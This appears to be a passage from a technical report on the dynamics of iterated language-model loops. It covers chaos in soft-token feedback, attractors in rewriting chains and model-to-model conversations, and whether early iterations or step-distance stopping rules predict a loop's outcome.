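δ(t) ≈ δ(0)e^(λt).

If each iteration multiplies a difference by s, then λ is the natural logarithm of the absolute value of s. A multiplier of 0.5 gives about −0.69, and a multiplier of 1.1 gives about 0.095. When λ is positive, differences grow until they are as large as the range the loop covers. A loop that stays bounded, never repeats and has a positive λ is chaotic in the usual sense.

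Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied such loops, mostly in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. A language model ordinarily picks one token at each step and takes it as the next input. Jones instead fed back a weighted average of all 151,936 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Each token has its own list of 896 numbers that serves as the model's input, and the loop averages these lists, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to that token coming next. The result, called a soft token, becomes the next input. Each soft token replaces the previous one after the same short prompt, so the context never grows.

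Jones varied the temperature and the strength of steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state at a middle layer. A smooth change in either setting can produce an abrupt change in long-run behavior, called a bifurcation. In one case, the loop can alternate between "is" and "it" at steering strengths just below 0.0628. At 0.0628, this stable cycle meets an unstable one and both vanish in what is called a fold.

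Just past the fold, the cycle no longer exists, but the loop still moves slowly through the region where the cycle used to be. Jones started the loop at the edge of this region and counted how many times it cycled through the two words before leaving.

| Steering strength beyond the fold | Rounds before leaving | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 144 | 288 |
| 0.00001 | 71 | 142 |
| 0.00003 | 34 | 68 |
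| 0.0001 | 14 | 28 |

In the first row, the loop moves almost periodically for nearly 300 steps before it departs. An observer who saw only the first hundred steps would probably conclude that it had settled. The delay was predictable, but only with access to the model's internals. Using the model's derivatives near four other folds, Jones forecast 48 such delays before running the tests, and 42 of them fell within one round of the forecast.

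A loop can also become chaotic through period doubling. One loop repeatedly writes a blank line, "The" and "existence", returning to the same state every three steps. As the steering changes, it takes six steps to return exactly, then 12, then 24. The most probable tokens stay the same, while their probabilities alternate. Each doubling needs a smaller change in steering than the last, and the ratio between successive changes approaches 4.669, Feigenbaum's constant, which appears in many systems that become chaotic this way. Jones followed nine doublings, and beyond them the loop is chaotic.

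### Repeating text can hide a chaotic state

In one of Jones's runs, the most probable tokens repeated every seven steps throughout the 2,000 steps measured, but the internal state was chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.091 per step. At the last position in the cycle, a double line break was always the most probable token, but its probability varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating.

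At that rate a small error doubles every ln 2/0.091 = 7.6 steps, or slightly more than one round of the text. An error of one part in ten billion reaches 1% after about 200 steps. Measuring the initial state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 25 steps, so extra precision soon stops being worth the effort.

Someone who cared only about the most probable tokens could still have forecast all 2,000 steps perfectly after seeing the cycle a few times, so chaos in the state does not always make the text unpredictable. It did in other runs, where Jones started copies of several chaotic loops with a difference of 10^−10 and their texts first diverged after 10 to 151 steps. Rounding errors can also be enough to change the text. When Jones changed only how the computer grouped the calculations, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones.

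A loop can also look chaotic for a long time and then settle. Jones took 384 settings classified as chaotic from short runs and continued the runs for 100,000 steps. In 65 cases, the loop settled into a periodic cycle, after between 600 and 97,500 steps.

A short record can be enough to identify the kind of motion under way, even when it is not enough to predict the path. In a sample of 24 settings, Jones used the model's derivatives along about 20 recorded steps to estimate whether the exponent was positive or negative. In 23 of them, the sign matched that of the following 2,000 steps. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, which most developers who rent a model do not have. Jones's scans also normally discard the first 300 steps, so the result is better evidence about short records than about opening steps. The sign of the exponent also would not have identified the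 loops that later changed from chaos to a cycle.

### Ordinary text behaves differently

Most agents feed back words rather than the averages of words used in the soft-token loop. If decoding is deterministic and the context is finite, the state must eventually repeat, so chaos in the strict sense cannot last forever. If the model samples at random, two runs with identical starts can diverge. Ordinary loops also usually have a growing context. Jones does not claim that ordinary sampled generation is chaotic in the same sense as the soft-token loop.

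Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tested something closer to normal use. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, deterministically, so that it always chose the most probable token. They then made tiny changes to the numbers representing the prompt and compared the runs. In about 90% of pairs, the runs began with the same tokens, and the distance between their internal states sometimes even shrank. Then one token differed, and once it entered the context, the runs separated rapidly.

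An exponent estimated from the first tokens would typically have been negative, suggesting stability shortly before the runs split. Because the runs separate in jumps, Jaca and colleagues could not estimate a reliable overall exponent. They instead used the number of tokens before the first difference, which is a sensible measure but is known only after the runs have split.

How much past text the model can use also matters. When Jaca and colleagues restricted the model to a medium-sized window of recent tokens, the altered prompt dropped out of the window before it had changed any output, and the runs never separated. With a large window, the prompt stayed available and the runs eventually split. This suggests that a difference in an early message can matter much later if an agent loop keeps its history. If the loop passes on only its latest text, two runs that produce the same text are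 back in the same state, and any hidden difference between them is gone.

Measurements of this kind can also mislead. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) describes a sharp, reproducible transition, located to three decimal places, that came entirely from how the test fed outputs back, not from any model. The same test also detected a real change in one model during its training. The two results looked alike, and telling them apart required changing the feedback method while keeping the model fixed, then changing the model while keeping the method fixed. An exponent measured in one loop should therefore not be treated as a property of the model until it also holds in a different loop.

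### Tipping points and critical slowing down

So far this report has assumed that the rule for each step stays the same during a run. If conditions change gradually, a loop that has long been stable can suddenly become unstable. Ecologists have looked for warnings of such tipping points in lakes, fisheries and other systems, and the warning they have studied most is critical slowing down.

As a system approaches certain tipping points, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the one-number model of a noisy loop, this happens as the multiplier s rises toward 1. Each disturbance lasts longer and overlaps with the next, so the values vary more and each resembles the previous one more closely. If s rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance increases about fourfold. The correlation between consecutive values, called lag-1 autocorrelation, equals s.

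The theory applies only when conditions change slowly compared with the system's recovery, leaving time to observe many recoveries before the tipping point. The disturbances must also be small, and the tipping point must be one where recovery slows to a standstill. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews experiments that met these conditions, including one in which yeast populations recovered more slowly as researchers reduced their density toward the point of collapse.

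They also review many cases in which warning signals fail. In one predator-prey model, the variance of the prey population falls as predation approaches the level that wipes out the prey, so someone watching for rising variance would miss the collapse. In another model, variance and autocorrelation both rise even though the population declines smoothly, with no tipping point. The warning can also depend on what is measured and what is disturbed. In a model with young animals, adults and predators, it appeared only in the number of young, and only when the disturbances affected the young alone.

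Falling variance can be a danger sign. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) simulated a population losing territory. As the territory shrank, the population stayed closer to its usual level and recovered faster, but a smaller drop was enough to make extinction inevitable. Variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half, which would normally look like increasing stability. All 5,000 simulated populations died out within 871 units of time.

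Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested whether critical slowing down can warn of honeybee colony collapse. Their models of collapse produce critical slowing down, and all the indicators they examined showed significant trends in simulations lasting 10,000 days, but that is more than 27 years of data. Real temperature records also showed the expected trends, but these barely distinguished colonies that later collapsed from colonies that survived, so they are of little use for deciding which hive needs help. A falling average temperature predicted collapse slightly better, but still only modestly.

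### Could a growing context be the slow change?

Neither Boettiger and colleagues nor Proverbio and colleagues studied language models, so it is an inference that their theory applies to agents. In an agent, the slow change would most plausibly be in the context. As the context fills with old errors and abandoned plans, the agent may take longer to recover from a bad tool result and eventually stop recovering.

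The analogy is weakest at the beginning of a run. If an agent starts with 1,000 tokens and adds 500 per iteration, the first iteration increases its context by half. At 100,000 tokens, the same addition increases it by only 0.5%. The change becomes slow only after many iterations, when it is too late to forecast from the opening ones. Seeing a trend in the multiplier would also take several of the 50-point windows that Krone and colleagues recommend, and many agent runs are shorter than that.

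A developer could test the analogy by running pairs of copies of the agent at several context lengths, adding a small irrelevant error to one copy in each pair, and counting the iterations until the two behave alike again. The analogy would have some support if recovery took steadily longer as the context grew, and if this increase was larger in runs that later failed than in runs that succeeded. A similar increase in both groups would repeat the problem with the beehives.

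### Jumps with nothing to see beforehand

Some sudden changes happen without a gradual loss of stability. Boettiger and colleagues describe how a large outside shock, or an unlucky random event within a system, can push it from one regime into another. They do not expect critical slowing down before either kind of change.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance in each iteration of sampling a bad decision from which it will not recover, and that this chance does not depend on what it has done so far. It will get through the first five iterations safely 95% of the time, but through 100 iterations only 37% of the time. A clean start does not improve the odds for the rest of the run. It is also weak evidence that the risk is low, since five clean iterations are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to 45% per iteration. It takes about 300 clean iterations to show that the risk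 is below 1%.

An outside event can be even harder to foresee. If the access key for a search tool expires at the 30th iteration, the first 29 are the same as they would have been with a valid key, so any method that uses only those iterations must give the same forecast in both cases. If keys expire during one run in 20, the best it can do is assign every run a 5% risk. A better model or a more sensitive measure of the agent's text would not help, because nothing inside the loop differs yet.

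Such failures are still partly predictable. When random disturbances cause the jump, the risk can rise as a system nears the edge of its stable range, so a developer may be able to estimate the risk without knowing when the jump will happen. For outside events, the useful information usually comes from sources other than the early steps, such as when a key expires, how much disk space is left or how often a service has failed in other runs.

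Compacting an agent's history changes it abruptly, at a time that is easy to predict. If an agent compacts its history at 100,000 tokens and each iteration adds 500, compaction will happen at around the 200th iteration. But the earlier iterations do not show which instructions will be missing afterwards.

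## Do loops that rewrite text show early where they will end?

A loop that only rewrites text avoids several of the problems in the previous section. It has no tools to fail or access keys to expire, and if each output replaces the one before, no history builds up. These loops are therefore a good place to look for early signs of where a loop will end. Several research groups have run them for 15 to 50 iterations and recorded every step. Only Perez and colleagues used the early steps to predict the late ones, but we can still use the other records to check what an observer would have concluded from the early steps.

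### One sentence, two prompts

Tacheny ran the loop twice with DeepSeek-R1 8B, for 50 iterations each time at a temperature of 0.8. Both runs started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." One prompt told the model to make the sentence slightly more fluent while preserving its meaning exactly. The other was the summarize-and-negate prompt from the first section.

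Tacheny measures similarity with the cosine between embeddings, adjusted to match human ratings of sentence pairs. Consecutive sentences in the rewriting loop had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, while those in the negating loop mostly had similarities of 0.2 to 0.6. Similarity to the original leveled off near 0.75.

To decide whether a loop has settled, Tacheny looks for clusters, which are stretches of consecutive iterations that stay close together in meaning. The rule has three parameters:

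- **Similarity.** Each sentence must have a similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before it.
- **Radius.** Every sentence must lie within a set distance of the cluster's center. Tacheny tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with distance defined as one minus similarity.
- **Patience.** A cluster survives two violations in a row, but a third ends it.

A loop is contractive if it eventually stays in one cluster, oscillatory if it keeps moving among the same few clusters, and exploratory if it never finds a stable one. Tacheny classified the rewriting loop as contractive and the negating loop as exploratory, and observed no oscillatory loop. The definition of exploratory movement includes the word "unbounded", but the movement can't literally be unbounded because embeddings of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. The negating loop's steps were about 1.0 long, or about 60 degrees between consecutive embeddings.

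Tacheny's suggestion that early iterations could reveal the regime remains untested. A single step would have been enough to tell these two runs apart, since their similarity ranges do not overlap. But anyone could have done so from the prompts alone, because one asks for small changes and the other asks for the opposite of the current sentence, which produces large ones. A real test would need many loops whose regime is not obvious from their instructions, and a forecaster who sees only the first few outputs.

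### The rewriting loop moved after it seemed to settle

How many clusters the rewriting loop forms depends on the radius.

| Radius | Iterations in each cluster |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0–3, 6–12, 15–17, 20–27, 30–47 |
| 0.2 | 0–18, 21–50 |
| 0.3 | 0–50 |

With a radius of 0.2, someone who checked at iteration 15 would have found a single cluster that began at the start of the run, and could have concluded that the loop had settled. A few iterations later, the loop left that cluster. The move was modest. The two cluster centers have a similarity of 0.89, and with a radius of 0.3 there is only one cluster. At iteration 15, it would therefore have been right to predict that the loop would stay in the same general area, but wrong to say it had already settled.

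The size of the steps did not reveal the move. Consecutive similarities stayed above 0.8 throughout, so the loop moved in many small steps and no large one. None of the sentences Tacheny prints from before iteration 20 mentions emotion, but every one from iteration 24 onward does, and the last refers to a "profound, shared emotional experience". The loop gradually added emotion that was not in the original sentence, even though the prompt told the model to preserve the meaning exactly.

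Tacheny also treats falling dispersion as evidence of convergence. Dispersion is the largest distance between any sentence in a cluster and the cluster's center. At a radius of 0.2, it falls from 0.177 in the first cluster to 0.150 in the second. At a radius of 0.1, however, the five clusters have dispersions of 0.065, 0.040, 0.040, 0.097 and 0.080, so the last two are the widest. The figures are also hard to compare, because a longer cluster has more chances to include an outlying sentence, so they don't establish that the loop was converging.

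### A cycle can look like constant change

In the negating loop, Tacheny found no cluster at any radius. Yet from iteration 20 to iteration 50, the sentences always alternate between denying that reality has a fixed truth or order (even iterations) and affirming it (odd iterations). The wording also recurs. Iteration 35 reads "Reality is an objective, unchanging truth that exists independently of human perception", which is nearly the same as iteration 14.

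The cluster rule cannot detect this pattern, because a cluster has to consist of consecutive iterations and here each sentence contradicts the one before. The rule could find an oscillation only if the loop stayed in each region for several iterations. Tacheny does not report similarities between sentences two iterations apart, so we do not know how closely the cycle repeats in the embeddings. The first dozen iterations would also have been a poor guide to what followed, because the subject moved from music to consciousness to the nature of truth, and an observer might have expected it to keep moving.

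Wang and colleagues designed their measure of paraphrase loops to catch such alternation. From the third round on, they calculate the edit distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier, as a share of the length. They then subtract the average distance from 1, so a score of 1 means that every text exactly repeats the one two rounds earlier. On English sentences, the score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B.

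This score is not enough by itself, because a loop that has stopped changing altogether would also score 1. A monitor needs both comparisons:

| Distance to the previous text | Distance to the text before that | Likely behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Settled, or drifting slowly |
| Large | Small | Alternating between two forms |
| Large | Large | Drifting, or in a longer cycle |

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a more demanding prompt that called for varied grammar. Texts two rounds apart still differed by only 33% on average, while a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 68%.

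Recognizing a two-step cycle takes at least four outputs, so that the third can match the first and the fourth can match the second. A three-step cycle takes at least six. Wang and colleagues produced a three-step cycle by requiring each new paraphrase to differ from each of the last two texts, which the model could do most easily by returning to the text before those. A monitor should compare each output with several earlier ones, because one that compared it with only the last two would have missed this cycle.

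### Why paraphrases cycle, and whether the cycle lasts

Wang and colleagues explain the cycles by saying that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B, so the model can always go back. They tested this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. At first, each new paraphrase was fairly probable given the previous text, but the previous text was improbable given the new one. Over the rounds, the perplexity of the previous text fell until it nearly matched that of the new paraphrase, so going back became about as easy for the model as going forward.

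Other reversible tasks produced similar cycles. On paragraphs, the score was 0.80 for paraphrasing, 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for clarifying, 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style, and 0.87 for translating back and forth. Switching randomly among four prompts or alternating among four models did not stop the cycles. Higher temperatures made the texts vary more but did not remove the cycle before the output became nonsense. Altering 5% of the text after every round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when the edits replaced words with synonyms, and to 0.62 when they swapped words around.

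The cycles were probably stronger than they would be in an ordinary loop, because the model produced ten candidate paraphrases in each round and the researchers kept the most probable one. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle. Many agents generate one sampled output per iteration, which is closer to picking at random.

Fifteen rounds are also too few to show how long a cycle lasts. In Tacheny's rewriting loop, one cycle ran five full times and then broke. From iteration 3 to iteration 13, every odd-numbered sentence says that music can "bridge cultural divides", and every even-numbered one says that it can "transcend cultural boundaries". The pattern ended at iteration 14, when an observer would have had good reason to expect it to continue. The loop left its first cluster a few iterations later.

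### Predicting generation 50 from the first ten

Perez and colleagues ran a version of the children's game of telephone with six language models, in which each "generation" received only the text from the one before. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write something new inspired by it, or to continue it. They ran five chains of 50 generations from each of 20 human-written texts, giving 100 chains for every combination of model and instruction. At each generation they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

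The instruction strongly affected where a chain ended. One starting text was an angry message to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 generations of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, it was still a message ending a friendship. With the instruction to take inspiration from the text, it had become an essay on authentic relationships, and with the instruction to continue the text, it had become a tribute to a dead friend.

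To find where chains are heading, Perez and colleagues plot each chain's final value against its starting value and fit a straight line:

value after 50 generations = I + s × starting value.

Here s covers all 50 generations at once, unlike the multiplier in the noisy linear model, which covers one iteration. If the same line also applied to the next 50 generations, and the 50 after that, the values would approach the point that the line leaves unchanged. At that point l = I + sl, so

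l = I/(1 − s).

This is the estimated position of the attractor, and 1 − s is its strength. A strength of 1 means the starting text has no effect on the ending value, and a strength of 0 means there is no pull.

Positivity, for example, runs from −1 to 1. If I is 0.36 and s is 0.4, a gloomy text that starts at −0.8 reaches 0.36 − 0.32 = 0.04 after 50 generations and about 0.38 after 100. A cheerful text that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.72 and then to about 0.65. Both are moving toward 0.36/(1 − 0.4) = 0.6. The attractor's strength is also 0.6.

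Perez and colleagues then fitted the lines again using only the first ten generations and compared the predicted attractors with the texts at generation 50. Of these studies, this comes closest to a real forecast. In their plots, the values had shifted toward the predicted attractors, and the final spread seemed to match the predicted strength. But they checked this only by eye, and they report no average error or comparison with a simpler forecast, such as assuming that nothing changes after generation 10. Shifting toward an attractor is also an easier test to pass than ending at it. One predicted attractor lay outside the range of the plot.

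It is easy to see how that could happen. In the example above, a slope of 0.4 over 50 generations corresponds to about 0.83 over ten, because 0.83 multiplied by itself five times is about 0.4. Suppose the starting texts have an average positivity of 0 and the texts at generation 10 have an average of 0.10, so that I is 0.10. The estimated attractor then depends heavily on s:

| Slope over ten generations | Estimated attractor |
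|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.92 | 1.25 |

The last value is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. A small error in the slope would therefore be enough to make a sensible forecast meaningless.

The forecast also applies to a group of chains. Each fit used ten generations from each of 100 chains, 1,000 outputs in all. Someone running a new chain could use the result to say where such chains usually end up, but the first ten generations of that chain alone would not have been enough to fit the line.

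Another problem is that only the first rewrite starts from text written by people, while later rewrites start from a model's own output. Suppose the first rewrite moved every text halfway toward the model's usual style and later rewrites changed nothing. The fitted slope would be 0.5, and the formula would predict further convergence that never happened. Fitting a line from generation 10 to generation 50 would help rule this out because it excludes the first rewrite.

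### Two meanings of convergence

Perez and colleagues found the strongest attractors when models continued the text and the weakest when they rephrased it. In a separate experiment with Llama 3 8B, asking for "radical" rather than "very minor" changes generally strengthened the attractors, except for length. These findings may seem to conflict with Tacheny's result, in which the gentle rewriting prompt produced the contractive loop.

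Tacheny measures whether one loop's later outputs stay close together, while Perez and colleagues measure whether loops with different starting points end up alike. A loop that returned every text unchanged would be perfectly settled by Tacheny's rule but would have an attractor strength of zero, because every text would stay where it started. Tacheny used only one starting sentence, so the experiment cannot show whether loops that start from other sentences would end up in the same cluster.

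The starting text is a good guide to how a chain will end when the prompt allows little change. If the prompt allows a lot of change, previous chains run with the same model and prompt are a better guide. The first few iterations don't have to be the main source of information in either case.

### Where a straight line fails

Perez and colleagues conclude that one interaction is not enough to predict what happens over many. Part of their evidence is a statistical test that compares the distribution of each property after the first generation with its distribution later on. In most cases the two distributions grew increasingly different, especially when the models had more freedom. The first output is therefore a poor substitute for the last, but it may still help predict it, just as height at age two helps predict adult height.

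A reversal between two models is more direct evidence. For one starting text, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B in the first generation of the inspiration task. After nine generations, Llama 3 8B's text was much less toxic than Mistral 7B's. A developer who picked the less toxic model after one generation would have picked the wrong one for a longer chain. This was only one of 20 starting texts, so it is not clear how often such reversals happen.

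A straight line also fails when chains can end near more than one value. For both Llama 3 models, the final distribution of positivity had two peaks. If half of the chains ended at −0.8 and half at 0.8, regardless of where they started, the fitted line would be flat and would put an attractor of maximum strength at 0, where no chain ended.

A different problem arises if the starting text determines which peak a chain reaches. If four chains start at −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, and the first two end at −0.8 while the others end at 0.8, the fitted slope is about 1.07. This is above 1, so the method would detect no attractor, although there are two. All the slopes that Perez and colleagues fitted indicated convergence, so the Llama chains cannot have followed this pattern exactly. But a forecast for them would still need to give the probability of each peak rather than a single value.

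Sudden jumps also make it hard to predict from early generations where a chain will end. In one chain, Mistral 7B was continuing a text about making xiangqi, or Chinese chess, accessible to people with disabilities. Generation 13 contained 12 hashtags and generation 14 contained 283. By generation 45, the text was little more than hashtags with short descriptions. Perez and colleagues removed the hashtags before fitting their lines, so the main results leave this behavior out. The hashtags in generation 13 may have been a warning, but a line fitted to the first ten generations could not have predicted the jump. In some chains like this one, the length later dropped back to its earlier level, which suggests that a runaway can be temporary.

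### Early scores rank models better than they predict damage

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests another kind of rewriting loop, in which models make an edit and then try to undo it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by expense category and then, in a new session, merges them back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original document every time. The test covers 52 fields, each with its own program to score how much of the original survives. After ten round trips, or 20 interactions, the average loss across 19 models was about 50%.

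Laban and colleagues argue that short tests are not enough, because the score after two interactions does not always predict the score after 20. They give two pairs of models as examples:

| Model | After 2 | After 4 | After 6 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 80.9 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 86.1 | 83.0 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 71.8 | 59.8 | 46.1 | 35.5 |
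| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 47.5 | 35.8 |

These examples are unusual. In 161 of the 171 possible pairs among the 19 models, the model that was ahead after two interactions was also ahead after 20. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. The first round trip is therefore a very good guide for choosing among these models, though it is least reliable when the scores are close.

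The first score is much worse at predicting how much damage there will be. If every round trip preserved the same share of the document as the first, GPT-5 would end at 0.915 to the power of 10, or about 41%, and Kimi K2.5 at about 39%. Their actual scores were 48.3 and 64.1. The same calculation is too pessimistic for all 19 models because the losses slow down over time. They slow down far more for Kimi K2.5 than for GPT-5, which can't be seen from the first score. Two more round trips would have shown most of the final gap between these two models, which was 11.4 points by the sixth interaction and 15.8 at the end.

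All of these scores are averages over many documents. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, so the smooth averages probably hide sudden drops in individual documents. A ledger that is intact after three round trips may lose a whole category in the fourth, so an accurate forecast of a model's average score may still be wrong for a single file.

### When two models talk to each other

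Conversations between models differ from the loops above because the history stays in the context and there may be no task to return to. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the testing report released with the model, describes conversations between two copies of the model with very open instructions. In 90–100% of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then turned to effusive gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and some contained little except emojis or empty space. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it emerged without intentional training.

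Talk of consciousness in the early turns nearly always came before the spiritual stage, but it appeared in almost every conversation, so it is not much help in telling one from another. When Anthropic allowed the models to end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. Those conversations followed the same early pattern, going through philosophy and gratitude, but usually ended before reaching the spiritual stage.

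Early turns could also look completely unrelated to the ending. In automated tests where Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role, about 13% of the interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. In one, the model started by planning a criminal network with hidden servers and cryptocurrency laundering, and ended with short lines of Buddhist-sounding verse. Anthropic does not report whether the opening turns could have given a better estimate of an interaction's chance of reaching that state than the overall 13% rate.

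Averages can also be misleading here. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the spiral emoji appeared about 3,000 times, an average of 15 per conversation, but 2,725 of those were in a single conversation and most of the other conversations had none.

Other models end up in different states. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), a forum post, describes pairs of identical models that talked for 30 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design things together, such as an ever more detailed template for a "Growth Contract". The post's author says in the comments that the experiment did not include many repeated runs. One reader also questions whether Claude Opus 4.5's odd claim that it had been human all along was really an attractor. The claim came near the 30-turn limit, and the other copy later replied with a question, so the conversation was cut off before anyone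 could tell whether the claim was a lasting state or a passing mistake.

### The participants may matter more than the opening

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) is the most systematic study of conversations between models. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model arguing for a proposal and the other against. When both debaters were copies of the same model, the average trajectories of different models started in a shared region of embedding space, but each tended toward its own region as the debate went on. Discussions without assigned sides showed the same general pattern, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

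This suggests that the choice of models is a better guide to the ending than the opening turns, which look much alike. However, Ko and Geiping do not test any forecast, and one of their measures is weaker than it appears. They divide the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and treat any result above 1 as evidence of separation. But the result can never be below 1. Suppose two models both have endpoints at −1 and 1 on a line. Each model's spread, the average squared distance from its center, is 1. The squared distances between the two sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, so the score is 2 even though the sets are identical. Four of their eight reported scores are below 2. The plotted trajectories and the repeated runs are better evidence that the regions differ.

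Pairing different models changes where each ends. Ko and Geiping draw a line from a model's usual endpoint to its partner's and measure how far along it the model moves. A value of 0 means the model ends level with its usual endpoint, and 1 means it ends level with its partner's. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the least, with an average of 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, with an average of 0.67. The influence also showed in the text, where Claude Haiku's partners began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku often does.

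In mixed conversations, the models moved toward the endpoints their partners usually reach with copies of themselves. They also moved sideways, away from the line between the two models' usual endpoints, by about 0.8 of that line's length on average. For Claude Haiku, the sideways movement was almost three times as large as the movement toward its partner. Some of the sideways movement is probably ordinary variation between runs, which a comparison with repeated conversations could measure. Until someone makes that comparison, the usual endpoints can only indicate the general direction in which a mixed conversation will move.

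Results from one model may also not hold for its successor. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of later Anthropic tests, gives the most common topic in 200 conversations for each of several Claude models. It was consciousness for Claude Opus 4 (about 35% of conversations), "performativity" for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 46%), and the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (about 50%). Even with the same setup, a developer who relied on records from Opus 4 would have expected the wrong topic from Opus 4.6. The figure for Opus 4 is far below the 90–100% in its system card, perhaps because the later tests counted only the main topic of each conversation.

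## Is a loop that has stopped changing a loop that is done?

Once a text loop settles, further iterations return nearly the same text. The settled answer may still be wrong, and an earlier draft may have been better.

### A stopping rule based on step distance

Shrivastava tested the writer-critic loop on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. The stopping rule ended the loop after two step distances in a row were below 0.06. Shrivastava tuned the rule on 20 questions and tested it on 60 others.

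In the cypress example, the rule stopped the loop at the fourth draft, which had a quality score of 0.62, but a later draft scored 0.66.

To compare stopping rules, Shrivastava ran each question's loop once for six iterations and saved every draft. He then applied each rule to the same saved drafts to find where it would have stopped, so random variation between runs could not explain differences between the rules. The table compares each rule with running all six iterations, which used about 11,000 tokens per question and had an average quality score of 0.670.

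| Stopping rule | Average iterations | Tokens | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two step distances below 0.06 | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always after three iterations | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always after one iteration | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Distance, critic and judge combined | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |

The distance rule saved tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but always stopping after three iterations saved more. Returning the first draft used the fewest tokens and had the highest average score, although its advantage of 0.030 could be due to chance (p = 0.17). If step distances predicted which questions needed more work, the distance rule should have beaten a fixed count for every question. These results therefore support using the rule to save tokens, but not to predict which loops will benefit from continuing.

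The combined rule also stops when the critic approves a draft or when a judge model's score does not rise. It stopped early but used more than twice as many tokens as running all six iterations, because it had to judge every draft.

Small steps were also too common to be a useful signal. Four in five of the 300 step distances were below 0.06, and the distances fell by only about 0.009 per iteration on average.

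HotpotQA may suit early stopping unusually well, because its answers are short and one draft is often enough. Shrivastava suggests testing the rule on longer writing, where later drafts can add more.

### The best draft is hard to find

Shrivastava also calculated the gain from an oracle, a benchmark that always picks the highest-scoring draft by using information no real stopping rule would have. The oracle raised the average score by 0.115, far more than any usable rule did.

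Some of that gain probably comes from noise in the scores. The judge scored each draft once, and the oracle chose the draft with the highest score and reported that same score as its quality. If all six drafts were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.09, choosing the highest would still appear to gain about 0.115. Shrivastava describes the judge as noisy but does not report the size of this error. Scoring every draft twice, then choosing by the first score and reporting the second, would give a fairer estimate.

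In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) found a similar gap in a task with known right answers. They trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to draw a box around an object described in words. The model then saw its own box on the image and revised it twice. A box counted as right if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered.

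The first of the model's three boxes was right in 79.6% of 505 test cases. Stopping when two consecutive boxes nearly coincided lowered this to 64.4%, and always taking the last box gave 64.0%. Using the correct answer to pick the best of the three gave 82.0%. After a second round of training, the model changed its boxes less, but stopping when they were stable was still less accurate than taking the first box (75.6% compared with 79.4%).

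Asking the model whether each box was correct did not solve the problem. The model sometimes produced a better box, but its confidence did not reliably identify it. Confidence correlated only weakly with box quality (about 0.22), and choosing the box with the highest confidence was still worse than keeping the first one.

### Less change without more right answers

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested whether repeated self-criticism improves answers when no new information enters the loop. Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, worked on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks in 144 sequences of ten iterations each. In half of the sequences, the model saw only its previous output and an instruction to improve or correct it. The other half also included one outside check, such as a calculation or a factual lookup, at the third iteration.

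Without the check, the edit distance between consecutive outputs fell by 55%, from 0.193 of the text in iterations 1–2 to 0.087 in iterations 6–7. The decline was 84% for Claude 3 Haiku, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed flat or fell slightly, and wrong answers persisted while the models kept changing their wording.

Despite the average decline, many individual runs had not settled. DeVilling counts a sequence as plateaued when its average change over three iterations stays below 0.05. Only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unchecked sequences plateaued by this measure, and only 4 did with a threshold of 0.02.

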